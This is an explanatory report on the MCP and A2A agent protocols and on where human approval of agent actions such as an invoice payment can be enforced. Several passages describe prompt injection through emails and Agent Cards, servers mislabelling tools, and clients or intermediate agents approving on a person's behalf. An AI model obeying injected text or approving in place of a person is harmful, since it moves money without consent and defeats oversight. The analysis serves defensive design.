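# Agent interoperability protocols, 2024 to 2026: the standards contest and human approval

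## What are agent protocols, and what is a human approval step?

Agent protocols are published rules for the messages AI agents exchange with software tools, data stores and one another. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, such as answering a customer's complaint or paying a bill. The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to other agents. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

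Many of an agent's actions pass through such messages, so the protocols are one place where designers could build in a person's approval. How much that would achieve depends on how an agent acts and how much of its behaviour a protocol determines.

### How a model comes to act

A language model produces text, so it cannot carry out a task such as paying a bill by itself. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) explains that a model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document, and sending the email. The model cannot see the results, so it guesses at them.

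Tool calls, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 as "function calling", take over the user's part. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. Developers give the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the details the function needs. While generating its answer, the model can write a short structured request that picks one function and fills in those details. Other software reads the request and runs the function. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model continues from there.

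Suppose that a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros. The agent reads the invoice and looks up the supplier in the accounts, and the model then writes a tool call. In MCP's format the core of the call could look like this, with an invented tool and invented details:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Example Supplies",
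      "invoice": "2026-118",
      "amount": 4800,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

The model has no direct access to the bank account. A program handles the request before any payment is made, and it can pause for a person's approval. However, the lines above don't show whether anyone has seen the invoice.

### Why a shared protocol saves work

Function calling did not give developers a common format. Each framework described its tools in its own way, as Ehtesham and colleagues note, and a tool that worked with one needed an adapter for the next. With M applications and N tools, developers may have to build up to M×N connectors, one for every pair. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of about M+N implementations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 20 agent frameworks and 50 tools need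 1,000 custom connectors without a protocol and 70 implementations with one. The 1,000 is a maximum, since few applications need every tool. The saving also depends on scale, because with two applications and two tools the count is four either way.

MCP grew out of this problem. In mid-2024 David Soria Parra, a developer at Anthropic, was tired of copying text between the company's Claude Desktop application and a code editor. He and a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, told the story in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025). They modeled MCP on the Language Server Protocol, which had freed the makers of each code editor from building separate support for each programming language. A2A applies the same reasoning to agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), agents from different frameworks could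 not hand work to each other until someone wrote custom code for each pair.

Researchers began trying to standardise communication between agents in the early 1990s, but their standards never reached the scale of the open web. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this failure to the agents, which lacked the general reasoning ability to make complex standards worth adopting. Language models later gave agents this ability.

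MCP provides a shared format, but it does not prescribe what a tool means or does, how its maker builds it, or how the application plans its steps, as *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) points out. Two payment tools could accept the same well-formed call, but one might send the money immediately while the other queues it until Friday.

### Protocol, product and policy

Whether anyone sees the 4,800-euro payment before it goes out depends on the protocol, the product and the company's policy, which are easy to confuse. The protocol sets the form of the messages, so that a call names a tool and carries certain details. The product is the application that implements the protocol, and its developers choose whether a confirmation box appears, what it shows and what happens if nobody answers. The company then configures the product according to its policy. If the finance department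 requires confirmation only above 5,000 euros, the agent pays this invoice without asking anyone.

MCP's designers deliberately let developers decide how to present tools to users. The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". MCP's creators gave Latent Space a commercial reason for this kind of freedom: application developers want their products to differ from other AI applications, and they can compete partly on how features appear.

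A company can also enforce its policy with separate software. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a checkpoint that tool calls must pass, with rate limits and an approval stage. Any component that hits an error denies the call. A company that installs such a gateway can have approval steps even if MCP doesn't require them. Policy can also replace a person's approval. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog described a draft extension for transferring files, in which the application gets the user's approval before it sends a file. When no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer is allowed.

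### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. The usual definitions come from Bradner (1997), *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a memo for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, but they have to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks an optional feature, and products with and without it still have to work together.

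The central sentence on human approval in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a recommendation: for safety, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Applications also SHOULD show confirmation prompts. The MCP overview uses stronger wording, that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but this "must" is in lower case and appears in a list of general principles.

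A SHOULD is not mandatory, so a developer may leave out the prompt, reasoning that users dislike interruptions or that the agent works at night when nobody is at a desk. Under the definition, the developer is expected to weigh this decision carefully but doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Two applications can therefore both follow the specification even if only one of them stops for approval at the 4,800 euros.

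Replacing SHOULD with MUST would make an application without the prompt violate the specification, but would not stop it from running. The Model Context Protocol guide to client features describes a similar limit for "roots", which a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in. The guide says that servers SHOULD respect those boundaries, not that they "MUST enforce" them, because "servers run code the client cannot control". Approval has the same problem in reverse, since a payment server cannot see what happened on the user's screen.

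Bradner's memo also allows MUST only where programs need the rule in order to work together, or where the rule limits behaviour that could cause harm. Programs can exchange tool calls without human approval, which counts against making it a MUST, but the harm done when an agent pays the wrong supplier is a reason to require it.

### Oversight hooks and their strength

An oversight hook is a message, field or state in a protocol that lets a person see, approve, stop or later check an agent's action. An approval step is an oversight hook where the action waits until a person accepts or refuses it.

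A human approval step can come at several points in paying the invoice. Before the agent starts, a manager can authorise it to pay this supplier up to a certain sum. When the model writes the tool call, the application can show the user the supplier, account and amount, and wait for an answer. The payment service can also hold the call and send back a question for the user. After the payment, an accountant can compare a record of the approval with the bank statement. This is too late to stop the payment, but the record can help establish who authorised what and perhaps recover the money.

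Hooks also differ in how easily a developer can leave them out. The table grades them from weakest to strongest.

| Strength | How it would apply to the invoice | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the text | The specification recommends that the application ask before it pays | The product still complies |
| Optional message | The payment service can send a request for confirmation in a standard format | The payment goes through without a question |
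| Required message | The payment service rejects any call that carries no approval | The payment fails |
| Signed record that others can check | The user's cryptographic signature covers this supplier and this amount | A bank or an auditor can detect the gap |
| Rule backed by conformance tests or law | A test or a regulator checks that the product asks | The product fails the test, or its maker faces a penalty |

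MCP's sentence about a human in the loop belongs in the first row. MCP also has a hook of the second kind. A server MAY answer a tool call by asking for more input. The request reaches the user through elicitation, MCP's feature for asking users questions, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it, as the Model Context Protocol client guide describes.

For the third row, MCP already has the mechanism but uses it for other purposes. Every request MUST include the protocol version, the client software and what that client can do, so a server can tell when one of these is missing. An approval field could work the same way. But the client software would fill it in, so a badly written or malicious client could write "approved" without asking anyone.

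Signatures address part of that weakness, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. What a signature proves depends on what it covers and who holds the key. A2A's first stable version added signatures to Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe themselves. These signatures identify the agent but don't show that a person agreed to anything. Some payment protocols go further with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

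Conformance tests check whether a product follows a specification, so they can fail a product for omitting a required message but not for ignoring advice. The grading also measures only how hard a hook is to omit. Someone can still give a signed, legally required approval by clicking without reading, and an application that is only advised to seek approval can ask a clear question at the right moment.

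### Why standards harden

The strength of a hook is easiest to change while few people depend on the protocol. As a standard spreads, developers write code that expects messages in a certain form, companies sign contracts that assume it, and users get used to the products built on it. After A2A version 1.0 froze in March 2026, almost everything in the guides from 2025 was wrong in its details, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. The second part of that guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, notes that the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so programs that looked for the old word needed rewriting. A newly required approval field would likewise mean rewriting every application that lacked it. With the July 2026 revision, MCP's maintainers adopted a formal deprecation policy meant to let the protocol change "without breaking what you've built",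 in the words of the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. But MCP is still changing in basic ways. That revision came twenty months after launch and was the largest so far, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, a basic part of how clients and servers had kept track of each other.

### Timeline

- 25 November 2024: Anthropic releases MCP. Until then, every new data source had needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.
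- March 2025: IBM launches the Agent Communication Protocol, another standard for messages between agents.
- April 2025: Google launches A2A. By this time both OpenAI and Google have announced support for MCP.
- August 2025: IBM's protocol merges into A2A.
- 25 November 2025: MCP's maintainers issue the last revision before the large one of 2026.
- 9 December 2025: Anthropic donates MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction, as the Model Context Protocol blog explains.
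- 12 March 2026: A2A reaches version 1.0, its first stable specification.
- 28 July 2026: MCP's maintainers publish the current specification.
- 17 August 2026: A2A joins MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.
- 22 October 2026: The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announces four more projects, which bring its total to ten, up from three at its launch.
- 11 November 2026: MCP's maintainers move to two releases a year, with no new features in the last two and a half months before each one. They plan the next release for 30 March 2027.

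## How does the Model Context Protocol work, and where can a person step in?

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a company's bookkeeping agent. It runs one client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. An agent that pays invoices might connect to one server for the accounts, another for email and a third for the bank. Under the March 2025 architecture (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the host handles the user's consent and passes each server only the information it needs. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.

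The host is therefore the natural place to ask a person for approval, because it controls the screen and receives the model's tool call before anything reaches the bank. But only the payment server can refuse to move the money. MCP has oversight hooks on both the host and server sides. A hook is weak if only the program that should ask the user can verify that it did.

### One payment, message by message

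MCP's messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request names a method and carries a number, and the reply repeats the number. Under the July 2026 revision, the client sends `tools/list` to find out what a server offers. For an invented payment server, the main part of the reply could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice from the company account",
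    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "supplier": { "type": "string" },
        "invoice": { "type": "string" },
        "amount": { "type": "integer", "x-mcp-header": "Amount" },
        "currency": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["supplier", "invoice", "amount", "currency"]
    },
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "idempotentHint": false }
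  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The schema specifies the details a call must contain. The client can reuse the tool list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) before requesting it again. The annotations indicate that this tool changes something and that repeating a call may have a further effect, such as a second payment.

The host gives this description to the model along with the user's request. The Model Context Protocol tools page calls tools "model-controlled", because the model can pick one without the user naming it. If the user writes "Settle what we owe Example Supplies", the model can choose `pay_invoice` and fill in the details. At this point the host may show the user a confirmation box, check the amount against a spending limit, or pass the call straight on. The client then sends this request:

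```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Example Supplies",
      "invoice": "2026-118",
      "amount": 4800,
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ledger-assistant", "version": "1.0"
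      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {}, "url": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` part identifies the revision the client follows and lists what the client can do, in this case show the user a form or open a web page. No field records who approved the payment, so the message is the same whether the host asked the finance manager or asked nobody.

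The server makes the payment and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Paid 4800 EUR to Example Supplies." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the payment fails, the server sets `isError` to true and explains the problem, for example that the invoice number doesn't exist. Clients SHOULD pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the details and try again. The second call may differ from the one the manager approved, so the host has to detect any change and ask for approval again.

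### The human-in-the-loop clause

The advice that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" applies just before the client sends the call. Besides confirmation prompts, the tools page recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and when it uses one. Its list of security measures adds that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and log tool use for audits. A user who sees the inputs has a chance to notice private data before it is sent.

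The host's developer decides whether to follow any of this. If the developer leaves out the prompt, the payment goes through, and the server cannot detect the omission. The Model Context Protocol overview includes the principle that "hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case too, and the same page makes such words binding only in capitals. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

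The clause has kept the same wording through all five revisions, and the draft for the next one leaves it unchanged.

| Revision | Verb in the clause | Other changes that affect approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol 2024-11-05 | SHOULD | The first specification includes sampling, with advice that users review it |
| Model Context Protocol 2025-03-26 | SHOULD | Tool annotations appear |
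| Model Context Protocol 2025-06-18 | SHOULD | Elicitation appears |
| Model Context Protocol 2025-11-25 | SHOULD | Elicitation gains a mode that sends the user to a web page |
| Model Context Protocol 2026-07-28 | SHOULD | MRTR replaces open connections, and the maintainers deprecate sampling |
| Model Context Protocol draft for the next revision | SHOULD | The clause stays the same |

Just above the clause, each of these pages also has the sentence "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

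MCP's maintainers have tightened other rules. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June 2025, one of the rules on how a connection starts and ends changed from a SHOULD to a MUST. The rules for showing a server's questions to the user were recommendations when elicitation was introduced and are now requirements.

The difficulty of enforcement doesn't fully explain why the clause stayed as it was, because the maintainers made proper display of a server's questions a MUST even though the server can't see whether a client complies. One difference is that the display rules apply only after a server sends a question, so they don't prevent agents from running unattended, whereas a mandatory human in the loop would rule out an agent that pays routine bills overnight.

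### Tool annotations

Tool annotations could help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that they describe whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has a further effect, and whether the tool reaches beyond its local environment. With these labels, a host could let the agent look up a supplier without asking and stop it only before a payment. The user would see fewer prompts, and only for actions that matter.

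The weakness is that each server labels its own tools. A malicious server could mark `pay_invoice` as read-only, and a host that relied on the label would send the payment without asking the user. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Only the client can apply this rule. If it doesn't, no message fails, and its users bear the risk. The tools page gives no test for which servers to trust, so the host's developer or the user has to decide.

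Tools can also be dangerous in combination even when each is labelled accurately. Suppose the bookkeeping agent reads email through one server and pays through another. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank account. The email tool is correctly labelled as read-only and the payment tool as one that changes things, but together they let a stranger's text lead to a payment. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations makes this point about stolen data and concludes that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server".

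One reader quoted in the post proposes labeling tools by whether they read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out. Once the agent had read something untrusted, the host would block any action that could leak data, or require a person's explicit approval. Developers had filed five proposals for new annotations by March 2026. A Model Context Protocol interest group still lists how annotations relate to human-in-the-loop requirements as an open question.

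### Questions from the server

Elicitation lets the server start the approval step. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user a short form with text fields, number fields, tick boxes or lists of choices, and sends the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client sends the user to a web page, and what the user types there never passes through the client. Servers MUST use URL mode for secrets such as passwords and payment credentials.

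The client MUST make clear which server sent the request and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. For a form, it MUST also let the user review and change the answers before sending them. These were only recommendations in the June 2025 Model Context Protocol elicitation page. The client reports one of three actions: "accept" if the user submitted the form, "decline" if the user refused, and "cancel" if the user closed the window without choosing. "Cancel" also covers technical failures, such as a page that didn't load. A payment server that treats "cancel" as a refusal avoids paying without approval, though it may block a payment that the manager wanted.

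Elicitation is optional for both the server and the client. The server MUST NOT send a question that the client hasn't declared it can handle, so with a client that lacks this support, it has to either refuse the payment or make it without confirmation. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog includes an error code for a missing client capability, which gives the server a standard way to refuse.

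### How the July 2026 revision changed confirmations

Before July 2026, a remote server that needed to ask the client something in the middle of a call sent a request over a stream and held the stream open until the answer came. The client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that every later request had to include. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, operators had to route each client back to the same machine and keep a shared store of sessions. This was awkward for companies that ran their server on many interchangeable machines.

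The revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any of the server's machines can handle it. The maintainers introduced the multi round-trip request for questions to the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* sums up the idea as "Return, don't call back": the server ends the exchange by replying that it needs input, and the client repeats the whole call with the answer attached.

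In the invoice example, the server receives call number 2 and sends a question back instead of paying:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay 4,800 EUR to Example Supplies for invoice 2026-118?",
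          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "approve": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-string"
  }
}
```

Call number 2 is now over, and no money has moved. The client shows the question, and the manager ticks the box and submits the form. The client then sends the call again under a new number (the `_meta` part is left out here):

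```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Example Supplies",
      "invoice": "2026-118",
      "amount": 4800,
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-string"
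  }
}
```

The server checks the answer, pays, and sends the usual result. It has to check both "accept" and the value of `approve`, because "accept" means only that the manager submitted the form. If the manager left the box unticked, the client would send "accept" with `approve` set to false. The server also chooses the box's starting value. Clients that support such defaults SHOULD fill them in, so a server could, by mistake or by design, show the manager a box that is already ticked.

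The `requestState` string lets the server resume a request without storing the first call. The server writes whatever it will need into the string, and the client MUST return it unchanged. A hostile client could try to alter it, so the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects authorisation or business logic, servers MUST protect it with a cryptographic check and reject any string that fails.

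Servers SHOULD also include the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a fingerprint of the request's important details. If the manager approves 4,800 euros and a faulty client repeats the call with 48,000, a server that compares the fingerprint will detect the change and reject the call. But the fingerprint is only recommended, and the server's developer decides which details it covers. If it covers the amount but not the supplier, a client could use the manager's approval to pay someone else.

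A client could also send the approved call twice. Until the expiry time, the second call would pass the same checks as the first. A server that must accept an approval only once MUST enforce this itself, for example by recording which approvals it has already used. So a payment server still has to store information between calls, even though the protocol no longer requires it.

None of these checks shows that a person saw the question, because the client itself writes "accept" into the message. A form-mode confirmation therefore protects the company from the model's mistakes when the client is honest, but does little against a dishonest client.

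The change has made confirmations more practical for some companies. Supabase, which hosts databases, runs its MCP server without sessions. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post that the company had long planned to support elicitation, but "it wasn't something we could do easily". With MRTR, its tools can check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. In the same post, a Cloudflare director lists approvals through elicitation among the uses the company's software now supports. These statements come from partners at a product launch and describe what the companies can build or plan to build, not how many servers ask for confirmation.

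Security researchers saw a drawback in the new design. Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at the internet company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are "now entirely dependent on how developers implement them". For example, a server that skips the cryptographic check on `requestState` will still exchange messages with every client.

### No questions out of nowhere

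The July revision's rules on message patterns also forbid servers to start their own requests, so servers can question the user only in reply to a client's call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Earlier revisions had recommended that servers ask only while handling a call. The maintainers promised in their May 2026 blog post that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere", because every question traces back to something the user or the user's agent started.

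This makes it harder for a malicious server to interrupt a user with a fake request. The question could still surprise the manager, because the agent may have made the call by itself. The rule can also hinder oversight. If the bank's server flags the supplier's account as possibly fraudulent an hour after the payment, it can't use elicitation to warn the user until the agent makes another call.

A manager asked on Friday to approve a payment may not answer until Monday, and an ordinary tool call isn't suited to waiting that long. If both the client and the server support the optional Tasks extension, the server can reply with a reference to a task. The client can then check on the task later and supply input when the server requires it.

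### Approval on the bank's own page

URL mode can make a confirmation harder to fake. The payment server replies with a link to a page at the bank, where the manager logs in, sees the invoice and approves it. The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before it opens the page. It MUST open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user types.

The client again reports "accept", but here this means only that the user agreed to open the link. The client gets no direct report of what happened on the page. When it repeats the call, the server checks whether the manager has finished and, if not, can send the request again. A client can falsely report that the user agreed to open the page, but it can't approve the payment without the manager's login. Of MCP's approval steps for a single action, this one depends least on accurate reporting by the client.

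Asking a user to open a link has its own weakness, which the elicitation page illustrates with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice starts a request that produces a link for connecting an outside account, then tricks Bob into opening it. Bob logs in, believing he is connecting his own account, and the server attaches his access to Alice's identity. The server MUST therefore verify that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, for example by checking who is logged in to the browser.

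URL mode takes more work to build than a form, because the payment service has to create the page and its login. The user also has to leave the application, which may be acceptable for a large payment but tiresome for a ten-euro one.

### Review of sampling requests

Sampling once gave users another place to step in. It let a server that needed a language model, perhaps to summarise an invoice, ask the client to run the request on the host's model. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) still recommends that a person be able to refuse such requests, edit the prompt, and review the answer before the server receives it. If the model also uses tools, the page's diagram shows four approvals for one round of tool use, covering the first request, the tool calls, continuing with their results, and the final answer.

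The overview's language was stronger. Its first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) included the principle that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests". The line was still in the November 2025 *Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but the 2026 overview no longer includes it.

The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, partly because few clients had adopted it. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change attributes the low adoption to complexity, and lists human approval among the things that made sampling hard to implement, along with model selection, security and tool support. Under the maintainers' deprecation policy, sampling stays in the specification for at least a year. The Model Context Protocol register of deprecated features lists the first revision on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it.

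As a replacement for sampling, the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide for TypeScript developers recommends that servers call a model provider directly with their own API key. These calls don't pass through the client, so the host can no longer show the user the prompt or the answer, or let the user refuse the request.

In practice the loss is probably small. Few clients supported sampling, so most users never had this review, and the specification only recommended it (a SHOULD). A server could always have avoided it by calling a model directly. Sampling also concerned the text a model produces for a server, while the payment itself goes through an ordinary tool call. Still, the case shows the risk of putting approval rules in an optional feature, because developers can avoid the rules by not supporting the feature.

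### Permissions through OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Under MCP's March 2025 rules, a server that requires authorisation refuses any unauthorised request with the standard web error 401. The client then opens a browser, where the user logs in and agrees to grant access. The client receives a token, a string that works like a temporary key, and includes it in every later request. If the token doesn't cover an action, the server can refuse with error 403.

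The server enforces the login, so a client that skips it has no valid token and the payment fails. A server MAY also hide tools from the model by listing only those that the user's permissions allow. If a company gave its agent a token for reading invoices but not for paying them, such a server would leave `pay_invoice` off the list.

The user approves a type of action in advance. A manager who gives an agent permission in January to make payments has also authorised a 4,800-euro payment in June, without seeing the invoice. An agent can start with few permissions and request more when it first needs them. The manager then decides closer to the time of the first payment, but later payments can use the same permission. The July 2026 revision of the protocol clarifies how permissions accumulate.

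In some setups, no person gives consent to the server. The March 2025 revision makes authorisation OPTIONAL, and the July 2026 tools page still has advice for servers that don't check who is calling. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from the computer's settings. OAuth also lets a program log in as itself, and the March 2025 rules suggest this for an agent that checks a store's inventory. This kind of login identifies the program to the server but doesn't show whether a person approved the call.

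### Holding a payment at a company gateway

A company that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway can hold a payment there, whether or not the client or the server asks anyone. Until July 2026, a gateway had to open the body of every message to find out which tool the agent was calling. Requests sent over the web now have to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, the short lines that come before the body:

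```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
Mcp-Param-Amount: 4800
```

A company can use the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers to write a simple gateway rule that allows `tools/list` and supplier lookups but holds every call to `pay_invoice` until a manager approves it. Nothing the model writes can override the rule, and the client can't skip it as long as all its traffic goes through the gateway. Labeling a payment as a search in the headers doesn't work either, because servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree.

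The last header comes from the `x-mcp-header` line in the tool's description. A server's developer can use such a line to have the client copy a detail of the call, such as the payment amount, into a header. The gateway could then hold only payments above 5,000 euros. The detail has to be text, a whole number or a true-or-false value, so an amount that includes cents would have to be sent as text or as a whole number of cents. Developers SHOULD NOT copy passwords or personal data into headers, because every gateway along the route can read them.

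The headers only identify the call, and the company still has to supply the approval procedure. Clients SHOULD set time limits on tool calls, so a call may time out while it waits for a manager. If the connection breaks, the client MUST send the request again under a new number, and the gateway could then hold two calls for the same invoice. A manager who approves both would pay twice unless the server recognises the duplicate. When a server asks for confirmation through MRTR, the client sends the same call before and after the question, with the same headers, so a simple gateway rule would stop it both times.

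A gateway also can't check traffic that doesn't pass through it. The headers are required only when MCP runs over the web, and a server on an employee's laptop can exchange messages with the client directly. Some tool names also reveal too little about what a request will do. The tools page gives the example of `execute_sql`, which runs any database command it receives. A request to read one supplier's address and a request to delete the whole supplier list would both arrive under that name, so the gateway would have to read the command itself to tell them apart.

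## What happens to human approval when agents delegate to other agents?

When the company's own agent calls `pay_invoice` through MCP, the host receives the call first and can hold it until the finance manager approves it. But the company's bookkeeping agent might instead hand the whole job to a payment provider's agent, which picks its own tools and passes the transfer on to the bank's agent. The tool call that moves the money then never reaches the company's host, so the host can't hold it for approval.

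Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an agent can pause and request approval, and the request can travel back through several agents to a person. Any agent in between can also answer the request itself.

### A2A's four objects

Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that asks for work the client and the agent that does it the server. The payment provider's agent is both, because it works for the bookkeeping agent and gives work to the bank's agent. A developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation reduces the protocol to four objects:

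- An Agent Card is the file in which an agent describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Agents usually publish it at a fixed path on their own web domain.
- A Task is a piece of work, with an ID, a current state and a history.
- A Message carries text, files or structured data between client and server.
- An Artifact is something the task produces, such as a payment receipt.

The bookkeeping agent could start the payment with this message:

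```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Pay invoice 2026-118 from Example Supplies, 4800 EUR." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The label `ROLE_USER` marks any message from the client to the server, so it does not show that a person wrote the message. Here the client is a program, and the label would be the same if the manager had typed the sentence.

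A skill on an Agent Card can list the login or permissions a caller needs, but the card has no standard field for whether a person must approve the work. The card also tells the client where to send data such as an invoice, so a forged card could send that data to a stranger. The Agentic AI Foundation guide describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions. Clients SHOULD check a card's signature before trusting it, but signing is optional, and a valid signature doesn't make the descriptions safe for the model to read.

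### What opaque execution hides

A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. A remote agent doesn't have to reveal its tools, memory or plan, and the client receives only the card, the messages, the task's state and the artifacts. This lets a payment provider sell a service without revealing how it works.

A finance manager whose payment agent shows the status "working" for ten minutes can't tell whether it is carefully checking the supplier's bank details or has passed the invoice to a company the manager has never heard of. The receipt shows the amount, but not whether the agent read an email with hidden instructions along the way. The agent can send progress messages, but the manager has no tool logs to check them against.

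The remote agent also decides whether to create a task. For simple requests it MAY reply with a single message, which leaves the client nothing to follow or cancel. A payment agent that replied "Paid" in this way would give the company no chance to step in.

When there is a task, A2A allows some oversight. Several people can watch the task at once, and the client can ask the server to cancel it. However, the server only attempts the cancellation and may be too late. The request also covers just that task, and the cancellation rules don't require the payment agent to cancel the separate task it opened with the bank.

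### How a task moves between states

Version 1.0 has nine state values, each with the prefix `TASK_STATE_`.

| State | Type | What it could mean for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The payment agent has accepted the request |
| WORKING | Active | The payment agent is processing it |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Paused | The agent needs a detail, such as the due date |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Paused | The agent needs a login, a permission or an approval |
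| COMPLETED | Final | The agent reports that it has finished |
| FAILED | Final | An error ended the work |
| CANCELED | Final | The work stopped before completion |
| REJECTED | Final | The agent declined the work |
| UNSPECIFIED | Unknown | The state is missing or unclear |

A task usually goes from SUBMITTED to WORKING and then to a final state. The agent can pause the task and resume once it has what it needs. The agent can also reject the task, either immediately or later if it can't or won't continue. A task in a final state accepts no more messages, so a manager who notices the wrong amount after the task is COMPLETED has to start a new task to ask for the money back.

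By default, the client's request stays open until the task finishes or pauses. If it pauses for approval, the server replies with the approval request. For slower work, the client can ask for an immediate reply and follow the task afterwards. This suits a manager who takes days to answer, provided the server still has the task. The Agentic AI Foundation guide warns that the default storage keeps tasks in memory, so restarting the server before the manager answers would lose the pending request unless the developer has set up a database.

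### Who answers when a task pauses

A task enters the INPUT_REQUIRED state when the agent needs more information. In an example from the A2A Protocol Working Group, the client asks for a flight and the agent asks which cities to fly between. The client answers in a message with the same task ID, and the work resumes.

The definition of this state refers to "additional user input", but no rule requires the client to ask a user. If the payment agent needs the due date, the bookkeeping agent can look it up and reply, which saves the manager's time. But if the payment agent needs approval to pay, the bookkeeping agent can also reply without asking the manager, so the payment could go ahead without human approval.

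The AUTH_REQUIRED task state is for requesting authorisation, and the specification's examples include a person's approval before a destructive action. The agent MUST explain what it needs, unless it and the client have agreed on this some other way. The client can then reject or correct the request, supply the authorisation itself, or turn to "another human, agent, or service". If the client is working for another agent, it can also put its own task into AUTH_REQUIRED, which passes the request back to that agent. If every agent in the chain does this, the request eventually reaches a person.

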